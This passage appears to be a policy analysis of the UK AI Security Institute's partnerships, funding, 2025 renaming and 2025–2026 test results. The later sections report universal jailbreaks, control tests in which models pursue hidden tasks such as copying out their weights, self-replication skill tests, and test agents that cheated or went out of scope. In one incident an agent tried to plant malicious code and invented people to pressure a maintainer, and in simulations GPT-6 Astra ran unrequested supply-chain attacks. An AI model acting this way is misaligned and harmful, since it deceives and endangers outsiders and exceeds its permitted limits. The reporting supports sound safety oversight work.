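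Google DeepMind made the firmest safety promise in December 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, the company promised to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models", share information about signs of accelerating AI progress, and do joint research. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement, whose first two subjects were the effect of AI on the economy and ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

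Even this promise did not settle most of what the institute had said in 2024 that it needed. Google did not specify whether access would come before release, how long it would last, or whether testers would get a version without trained refusals. The rest of the document covered priority access for British scientists to some of the company's research tools, a possible package of its Gemini models for government departments, and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. Google had pledged earlier that year to invest £5 billion in Britain, according to Fortune (2025).

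The DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months and states that it gives Google no advantage in bidding for public contracts. That clause covers formal favouritism, but a company can still learn what a department wants while helping it explore possible uses. Firms outside such partnerships do not get the same opportunity.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Starmer's government and the Trump administration signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during the president's state visit. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure.

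The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* covers nuclear energy and quantum computing as well as AI. Most of its AI section concerns research, exports and "pro-innovation" policy. The last of eight points is about the British and American AI institutes, which would work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. This cooperation was meant "to promote secure AI innovation".

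The deal created no legal obligations and committed neither country to spending anything. It would take effect only alongside substantive progress on a wider trade agreement, so Washington could easily hold it back. In December the United States suspended it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, demanded "substantial progress" in the trade talks, and British rules on food and industrial goods frustrated American officials, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*.

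Officials resumed talks on the nuclear part in February 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Συνεργασία ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report. In late October Kirkwood still called the deal's revival "partial". By then the disputes included online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax, a 2 per cent levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. The two institutes had a separate 2024 agreement, so the suspension did not by itself end their cooperation, but ministers had included a technical partnership on AI risk in a package that depended on food standards.

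### Where the public money goes

The sums below come mainly from the one-year report. Several may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. The report does not specify whether the £2 billion for computing includes the money for the new supercomputer.

| Purpose | Amount | Kind of sum |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding public AI computing | £2 billion | Total, for the 2030 target |
| Next national supercomputer | Up to £750 million | Total, to build it and run it for five years |
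| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Total |
| TechFirst, a technology skills programme | £187 million | Total |
| Six AI and technology programmes, including help for firms adopting AI | £150 million | Total |
| Adoption in the areas around five growth zones | £25 million | Total, at £5 million each |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | Total |
| AI Security Institute | £240 million | Total, for four years from April 2026 |
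| AI Security Institute | £66 million | Annual, on the institute's own figure |

The government has committed about eight times as much to public computing as to the institute, partly because a supercomputer costs far more than a team of researchers. The institute also has priority access to state computing, so some of that spending helps it test models. The low figure for assurance, £11 million, is harder to defend, because ministers have often argued that people need to trust AI before they will use it.

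### Does safety help adoption?

Ministers prefer to explain their two aims by arguing that safety produces the trust that adoption depends on. Donelan made this argument in 2023, Clifford repeated it, and the one-year report called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth". As precedents, Clifford cited British financial start-ups, which had benefited from supervised trials of new products, and the country's cybersecurity industry, which regulation and assurance had helped to grow. The 2023 survey on what would make people more comfortable with AI is consistent with this argument.

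However, survey answers are a poor guide to what people will do, and millions started using chatbots without waiting for a law. The argument is more convincing for hospitals and banks, where a bad decision can ruin someone's life and managers need to know who is responsible. The government's best adoption figure comes from medicine, perhaps because medicine has a regulator that checks products. If so, that supports stronger sector regulators and better assurance. It does much less to justify the institute, whose main purpose is to help prevent a disaster and which would be worth having even if no firm adopted AI because of its work.

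The institute's work could still protect AI adoption by making a serious accident less likely. If an AI system caused mass harm, the public might turn against safe products as well as dangerous ones. This benefit is plausible, but nobody can measure it, and a finance ministry looking for savings will find it easy to ignore.

### Do the aims compete?

Growth and safety may compete for money, legislation and ministers' attention. The strongest evidence is that after Clifford asked for quick clarity on frontier regulation in January 2025, the government postponed its bill while it designated zones and signed agreements. When the government scored its own plan a year later, regulation was the weakest part.

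The funding evidence gives less support to this account. Ministers did not cut the institute's funding to pay for data centres, and some growth measures helped it. For example, a headhunting team that Clifford had recommended, with recruiters from companies such as Google DeepMind, helped the institute hire technical staff. A government that wanted only safety might have struggled to persuade the Treasury to pay for the institute's computers.

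Ministers may also have chosen not to make time for the testing bill, since the government found time for a data law in 2025. This suggests they cared less about the bill than their statements implied.

### Can a government scrutinise the companies it is courting?

More seriously, critics argue that a government seeking investment from AI companies will be reluctant to challenge them. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) found that businesses dominated access to ministers and senior officials on the growth zones. According to europeanpowell, businesses made up 79.3 per cent of the organisations at ministers' meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers had one meeting with a trade union. They met two community groups, both after deciding to designate those groups' areas. No environmental charity met a minister or top official while the government developed the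 policy.

Companies that build data centres were bound to attend many of the meetings about them, and the figures exclude meetings about testing models. The absence of environmental groups is harder to explain, because under the plan, ministers were supposed to deal with the sustainability of AI infrastructure.

Kirkwood recalls similar accusations that Starmer's government weakened regulation to look friendly to business and gave large technology firms too much influence over policy. Before taking office, Andy Burnham indicated that he would abandon this "tech boosterism". In August his government said it was willing to discuss the Digital Services Tax with Washington. This is evidence of pressure on the government, but the tax was still in force in October.

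The institute's position makes the charge somewhat credible. DSIT housed the institute until the government abolished the department in July 2026, and the secretaries of state responsible for the institute also signed the memoranda with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A minister who has just announced a company's investment has reason to dislike a report that embarrasses the company. The companies can also withhold models from the institute, which makes it cautious even without instructions from a minister.

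None of this shows that the institute has softened a finding. In 2024 it publicly reported that it could routinely get round the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic signed its memorandum three months later. Companies that want government contracts may also have more reason to cooperate with testers. Google promised priority access in the same document that set out its hopes of supplying government departments, and Britain might have found that access harder to get in an agreement about safety alone.

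The risk is greater where ministers decide for themselves. They choose whether to introduce a bill, how much to ask of a company and how strongly to object when it refuses, and outsiders cannot easily find out what they conceded in private. Holding back on regulation has not secured reliable investment either. Britain had passed no law on frontier models when OpenAI put Stargate UK on hold and Microsoft left the Essex project, and a testing law would not have changed the price of electricity or the wait for a grid connection.

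## From Safety Institute to Security Institute, February 2025

Four weeks after the government published Clifford's plan for AI growth, Britain refused to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Three days later, on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but his department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

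### The refusal to sign in Paris

People noticed when Britain did not sign the Paris declaration, because it had started this series of summits at Bletchley. Sixty countries signed, including France, China and India. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, they promised to widen access to AI, develop it safely and openly, and make it sustainable for people and the planet. They also noted that the summit had discussed AI's energy use, for the first time in the series.

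The British government agreed with much of the declaration but objected that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with the challenge AI poses to national security. It did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a Downing Street spokesman as adding that the declaration did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". Baroness Twycross (2025), a culture minister, was still citing governance and national security as the reasons in July.

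The complaint about vagueness is hard to take seriously because the British government hosted the Bletchley summit, whose declaration contained no binding duty or firm deadline. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The complaint about national security is more believable, because Kyle made it the focus of the institute's new identity the same week.

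The United States also refused to sign. It gave no official reasons, but Vice-President JD Vance made its position fairly clear in his speech to the summit. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and said American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". The German broadcaster DW reported that he left after speaking and missed the closing address, in which President Emmanuel Macron of France argued for both regulation and less red tape. The Law Gazette wrote that Britain and the United States had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", since Britain wanted more in the text about danger and Vance wanted fewer rules.

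Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said the refusal put Britain's reputation for safe and ethical AI at risk. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal. UKAI wanted Britain to keep working closely with American partners and doubted that environmental promises would fit with the industry's need for more energy. Downing Street denied that working with the Americans had played any part in the decision, saying, "This isn't about the US."

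### What Kyle announced

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, a meeting about defence and foreign policy. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

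The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The team's early work would include research on how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers announced the Anthropic memorandum in the same press release.

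The sentence about bias and freedom of speech was the most disputed. At the institute's launch in November 2023, the UK government had promised to explore every risk "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms to test for, and suggested building tools to find bias in training data. It did not include freedom of speech among the testing priorities, so ministers ruled out work on free speech that the institute had not planned to do.

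Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched "public expectations" of such a body, though he cited no survey. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, "open or closed". This was not entirely new, because the founding paper had already put open-source systems within the institute's scope. Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. Loss of control therefore remained part of the institute's job, although the new name suggested a focus on spies and criminals.

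### How much the testing changed

The institute had published one substantial piece of work on bias, in February 2024. Besides the study of careers advice, the institute repeated an earlier experiment on image generators and found that newer models made better pictures but still produced stereotypes. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still drew people with mostly non-white faces.

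Even then, the institute planned for its future work on society to focus on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. Its first published test results, in May 2024, covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. By October the institute described its work on society as finding out whether AI could manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice was safe, and did not mention bias. Judging by what it published, the institute had been moving away from bias for about a year before Kyle excluded it.

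The AI Security Institute set out its new priorities in *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025. It still called itself the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research".

| Subject | Before the renaming | Research agenda of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | A testing priority from the start | More than 80 automated tests |
| Chemical and biological misuse | A testing priority from the start | Continues, with details withheld |
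| Other crime | No separate team | New criminal misuse team |
| Bias | In the remit, with one published study | Not among the six areas of risk |
| Manipulation of people | Part of the work on society | A separate area, "human influence" |
| Wider effects on society | Part of the work on society | "Societal resilience", new for 2025 |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous systems, early work on safety cases | More tests, with control and alignment teams |

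The criminal misuse team began by measuring how readily models would help with crime. Officials wrote questions, such as how to embezzle money without alerting the auditors, and expanded them into a large set by rewording them many times. A second model marked each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial reply or a substantial one. The institute acknowledged that these tests covered only single written exchanges. The tests also measured whether a model complied rather than how much its advice would help a criminal, which the team planned to study with human volunteers.

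Some everyday harms, including several that the critics had worried about, came back under the heading of societal resilience. The institute planned to track job losses, overreliance on AI, and unreliable answers that could damage someone's health. But it intended to study these as large-scale risks to the country, so a woman unfairly rejected by a hiring tool would still have to look elsewhere for help.

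### From measuring risks to reducing them

The larger change after February 2025 was a greater focus on countermeasures to the risks that remained in the institute's remit. The AI Security Institute wrote in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that it had spent the previous year building tests and would now expand its research on countermeasures. It was hiring for teams on safeguards, control and alignment. It had also created a Challenge Fund offering grants of up to £200,000 to academics and non-profit organisations. According to techUK (2025), an industry body, the fund supported research on ways for people to monitor AI systems and intervene.

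Researchers on AI control assume that a model may be working against the people who run it, and look for ways to stop it from doing damage. The institute built ControlArena, a set of simulated computer systems modelled on those inside AI companies. Researchers give a model a legitimate job, such as a programming task, and a hidden one, such as copying out the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They then test whether protective measures, such as a second model watching the first, catch the model doing the hidden job. The institute also wrote 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

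Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend, so that they do not try to cause harm. The institute's team concentrated on honesty, because a model that reliably told the truth could help with other safety research without secretly sabotaging it. One method it studied was debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer so that a less capable judge can assess it. However, a dishonest debater can quickly produce a tangled argument that would take an honest debater exponentially longer to refute. The team hoped to find conditions under which the honest debater would still win.

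In a post about the agenda, the AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote that no known technical measure was reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence. Alignment work was more speculative than most of the work Kyle had described in Munich, and much further from ordinary police or defence work. The renaming did not cause it, since the institute had already begun studying safety cases in August 2024, and it continued to grow under the new name.

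### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, ARIA, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Researchers could apply for grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, and some could also get free computing time, advice from the institute's staff or venture capital.

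By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, received a grant to develop a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The part that checks is trained to have as little will of its own as possible.

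Bengio also sat on the project's advisory board. Expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals, which would have given him less influence over the result, but the institute did not explain in the announcement how it had handled his two roles.

The companies' money raises a similar question, because the institute tests OpenAI's models and now also depends on OpenAI for part of its grant programme. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft also contributed. However, the grants pay for research on methods, and their recipients do not decide how the institute reports on OpenAI. It also seems fair for a company that creates a risk to help pay for research into reducing it.

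Ministers presented the money as help for AI adoption. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Kanishka Narayan called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said alignment research "tackles this head-on". It is hard to see how it would, because a hospital could not use a theorem about honest superintelligence to find out how often its software misreads scans.

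The government promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026, but by August the AI Security Institute had written in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It gave no reason, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Why ministers changed the name

Some observers saw the renaming as a concession to Washington. Axios reported it alongside the Trump administration's move away from safety as a primary goal. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, written for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that it followed Vance's speech. The timing supports this interpretation, as does the odd reference to freedom of speech. The institute had not planned to study that subject, but Vance had just raised it when he spoke about censorship.

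Vance's speech can hardly have caused the change by itself, because arranging a new team with the Home Office normally takes longer than three days. But ministers knew the administration's views well before Paris. The strongest evidence that the change was not simply a concession is that the institute expanded its work on loss of control, the kind of worry Vance had mocked. A government mainly trying to please him would have had more reason to cut that work than to cut a little-used strand on bias.

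*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI models, places the renaming in a wider trend. The summit titles changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi, and the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. The paper acknowledges that each change had its own cause, but sees in all of them a shift in public emphasis away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. This is a fair description of how governments talked, but it fits the British institute's work less well, since the institute went on to test many more models.

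Others objected that the government was abandoning people already harmed by AI. In a statement published by UKAuthority, Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope, and that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle might go unaddressed. Full Fact called the change disappointing and accused the department of "downgrading" its standards, according to UKTN (2025).

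AI Now, an American research institute critical of large technology companies, feared that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the systems' weaknesses could endanger national security. The announcement does not support this fear, because it described the work with the defence laboratory as assessing risks. A more reasonable worry is that an institute so close to the security services will publish less.

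The critics were right that the government had gone back on a commitment, although the institute had done little to fulfil it. After February 2025, ministers could answer complaints that the institute published so little on bias by saying that bias was not its job. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change gave the affected public fewer ways to challenge the institute, and describes its legitimacy as "strained" because ministers had created it without legislation and shifted its mandate twice in 15 months. If an Act had made bias one of the institute's duties, Kyle could not have dropped it on his own, which is a practical argument for the statutory footing that ministers had promised.

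A more generous explanation is that the new name protected the technical work from politicians who had come to dislike the word "safety". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, came close to this view when he said, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

Events in the United States make this explanation plausible. Within a week of the British institute's renaming, Fortune (2025) covered reports of firings at the agency that housed the American institute. The American institute's director had already announced her departure. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed that institute and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed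 Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). That phrase leaves little room for research on loss of control. The British institute, by contrast, kept its chair, its place in DSIT and its alignment researchers.

Neither Kyle nor Hogarth gave political protection as a reason for the renaming, and the institute was in much less danger than its American counterpart. Protecting the institute's work was more clearly an effect of the renaming than a reason for it. The motives probably overlapped, since a name about security suited the Americans, described most of the institute's tests fairly well and was easier to defend to voters than one associated with distant catastrophes.

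### Who was left responsible for bias

Kyle kept responsibility for bias in his own department. He told Onwurah that DSIT was dealing with bias and freedom of speech through its work on AI assurance and initiatives such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, though neither was obviously related to freedom of speech. The Challenge supported the development of ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

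This was a sensible first step against bias that comes from how an employer or a benefits office uses a system. But an innovation challenge funds new ideas, and assurance firms check the products their customers ask them to. Kyle named nobody to test the frontier models themselves for bias before release, although the institute was well placed to do so because it already had access to them. Enforcement stayed with regulators such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which had no power to approve or refuse a new AI product.

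## What the institute's tests found, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, ten months after Kyle renamed it, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public overview of its two years of test results. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. It does not name the models or their makers, so readers could see how fast the technology was advancing but not which company had the weakest safeguards.

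### What models could do by late 2025

The best models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks less than 9 per cent of the time in late 2023 and half the time two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires a person with more than ten years' experience.

These scores probably understate what a determined attacker could get from a model. Staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also needed only about an eighth as many tokens (the small units of text it reads and writes) to reach a given score.

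In biology, the models had overtaken specialists on written questions. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent and the best models scored up to about 61 per cent. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44 per cent and the best models a little over 80.

In a human uplift study, the institute asked people without scientific training to write instructions for a virology procedure, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times higher with the model, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that odds ratio would mean that 54 per cent of the model group did, not the 94 per cent obtained by multiplying the success rate by 4.7.

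The institute also reported that novices had completed difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second result doesn't prove that the model helped, because the most able or determined people may also have used it most. Models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order.

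The institute also tested skills that a model would need for self-replication, which means copying itself to other computers. If a model could copy itself to computers that its developer did not control, people might be unable to switch it off. The institute tested each skill separately, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best success rate rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent in the summer of 2025. These rates are not the chance of a model escaping, because it would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing, and models were worst at the later steps, such as keeping access to a new machine.

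The institute found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose, although a few models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The institute's *Investigating models for misalignment*, published a month earlier, distinguished tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave. Most of the institute's published results were still about what models can do, but by the summer of 2026 it also had evidence on whether they would misbehave, some of which it had found by accident.

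### How well the safeguards held

The institute had found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works for many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. In tests of two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse and more than seven hours for the second.

That fortyfold improvement comes from comparing two models on one of the best-defended kinds of request. AISI found much less progress on other kinds of misuse, and basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. More capable models were not necessarily better protected, as differences in general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much effort a company put into its defences. This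 is encouraging, because companies can choose to make that effort or the law can require it.

### Persuasion and emotional support

The institute also studied whether models could change people's political views, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. It measured people's attitudes before and after conversations with different models. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade made more difference than size. A small open model trained this way could rival a much larger commercial one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

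A separate study of ordinary chatbot use was more reassuring. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32 per cent of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters. In experiments, chatbots and internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost exactly the same amount. This is compatible with the persuasion study, because a voter looking up a party's tax policy is not usually talking to a system built to change their mind. A campaign could build such a system, though, and the persuasion study suggests it would not need a frontier model.

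In another survey, of 2,028 people, a third said they had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4 per cent said they did so daily. During an outage at a companion chatbot service, posts on a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many described anxiety or lost sleep. People who join such a forum are probably more attached to their chatbots than most, so the posts show that some users are dependent but not how common dependence is.

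### How fast cyber skills are growing

Scores on a fixed set of tasks are a poor measure of a trend because they stop rising once models can do everything in the set. The institute therefore also estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, focuses on the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

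In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At the slower rate, the length grows about 2.8 times in a year, and at the faster rate about 5.9 times. Starting from 16 minutes, it would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would be more than four times as long at the faster rate as at the slower one.

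Two models then exceeded both trends: Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute did not know whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump. It could not tell from its tests, because the longest task took a human expert 12 hours, only six took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

The institute also acknowledged that it had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare new models with old ones, but this limit makes the newest models look weaker than they are. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model the institute left out, and the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software skills. The exact rate is uncertain,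 but there is good evidence that progress was much faster than the institute had thought in November.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The institute's best-known result of 2026 came from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

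By May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial system and which the earlier version had failed to solve. A model can therefore change significantly without a new name, which is a problem for any scheme that tests it only once before release. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, which the institute took as a sign that the gains went beyond a single family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

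In December 2026 the institute published results from a harder network, Zero Energy, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Its staff had reviewed the network's design for security and had not planted a way in, so the model had to find one.

| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
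| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11, with one more cut short by a fault |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

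The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try, and a typical run cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though no passwords. The test therefore shows what an attacker might do once inside a network, but provides little evidence of how hard it would be to get in.

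The Last Ones has a similar limit, because the model starts with access to the network. No security staff watch for intruders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Success there is good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a small, poorly defended organisation, but weak evidence that it could do the same to a bank whose security team might cut it off early. The institute acknowledged this in April and planned to build networks with active defences.

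Sceptics also doubted that Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on many cyber tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair objection to the more dramatic predictions. But the institute tested models with the developers' protections against cyber misuse switched off, so the absence of a catastrophe could also mean that the protections worked.

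### How long the protections buy

Such protections only help while the most capable models stay under their developers' control. In July 2026 the institute compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

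The four-month figure comes from 70 short cyber tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released in February. On the longer attack in The Last Ones, it only matched a model from the previous November. The institute had few networks to test on, so it trusted this comparison less. It was also unclear whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked cyber skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

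Open models were often cheaper too. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove them.

If the gap held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned that it could not predict this from its results, because the latest closed models had improved sharply. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it also trailed the leading American closed models in cyber skills. The gap still gave defenders some time to prepare, but probably only months.

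### Nineteen actions on the live internet

On 28 July 2026 the institute discovered that some of the agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. It had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and it later found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5, a newer model that Anthropic offers only by invitation, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, most of the actions came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

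That agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used software and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. The agent also contacted other people directly. One agent left messages offering to cooperate, which later agents found and used. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were looking for ways to complete the challenge, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

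By the institute's figures, Mythos 5 crossed the line in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These figures do not show how the models behave in ordinary use, because the institute had switched off the developers' cyber protections and, in some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge legitimately. The faulty instruction does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same with correct instructions. The institute was also unsure when the agents knew that their targets were real.

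The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, so this was not an escape either. Its other tests already had detailed controls on what agents could reach online, but it had made an exception for the one kind of test in which it asked models to attack things. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring their actions as they happened. A general security alarm detected unusual traffic three days after the first action.

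The institute had some warning before its agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July. In April it had reported that an agent in one of its test environments worked out which organisation was running it and inferred a staff member's identity. On 21 July it announced that every model in its cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, which it defined as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of a cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After the incident in its own tests, the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

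Earlier in July, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described how the institute had used models to look for faults in its own computer systems. Such a check can show whether an agent could break out, but not what it would do with access that staff had given it on purpose.

The institute handled the incident better than it had prepared for it. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alarm, told the people affected, and published their account a week later. By then they had searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute planned an outside review by METR, monitoring during tests, and a rule that staff must justify any internet access. It also confirmed that others had commonly used the same settings. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in its own cyber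 tests, in which models that had been told they were in a simulation were connected to the internet by mistake.

According to Out-Law, a legal news service, some commentators had wondered whether the companies were publicising their incidents to show off their models' power. The institute's disclosure makes this less plausible, because the institute had no model to sell and the episode embarrassed it.

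### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

After July, the institute needed a way to test for the same behaviour without endangering anyone. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it used a second model to simulate everything Astra appeared to do, including its contacts with outsiders, so no action reached a real system. The institute described the tests in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack corrupts software to reach the people who use it.

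GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked it to. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When the institute rewrote the instructions to allow only a list of local targets, Astra still sometimes attacked others.

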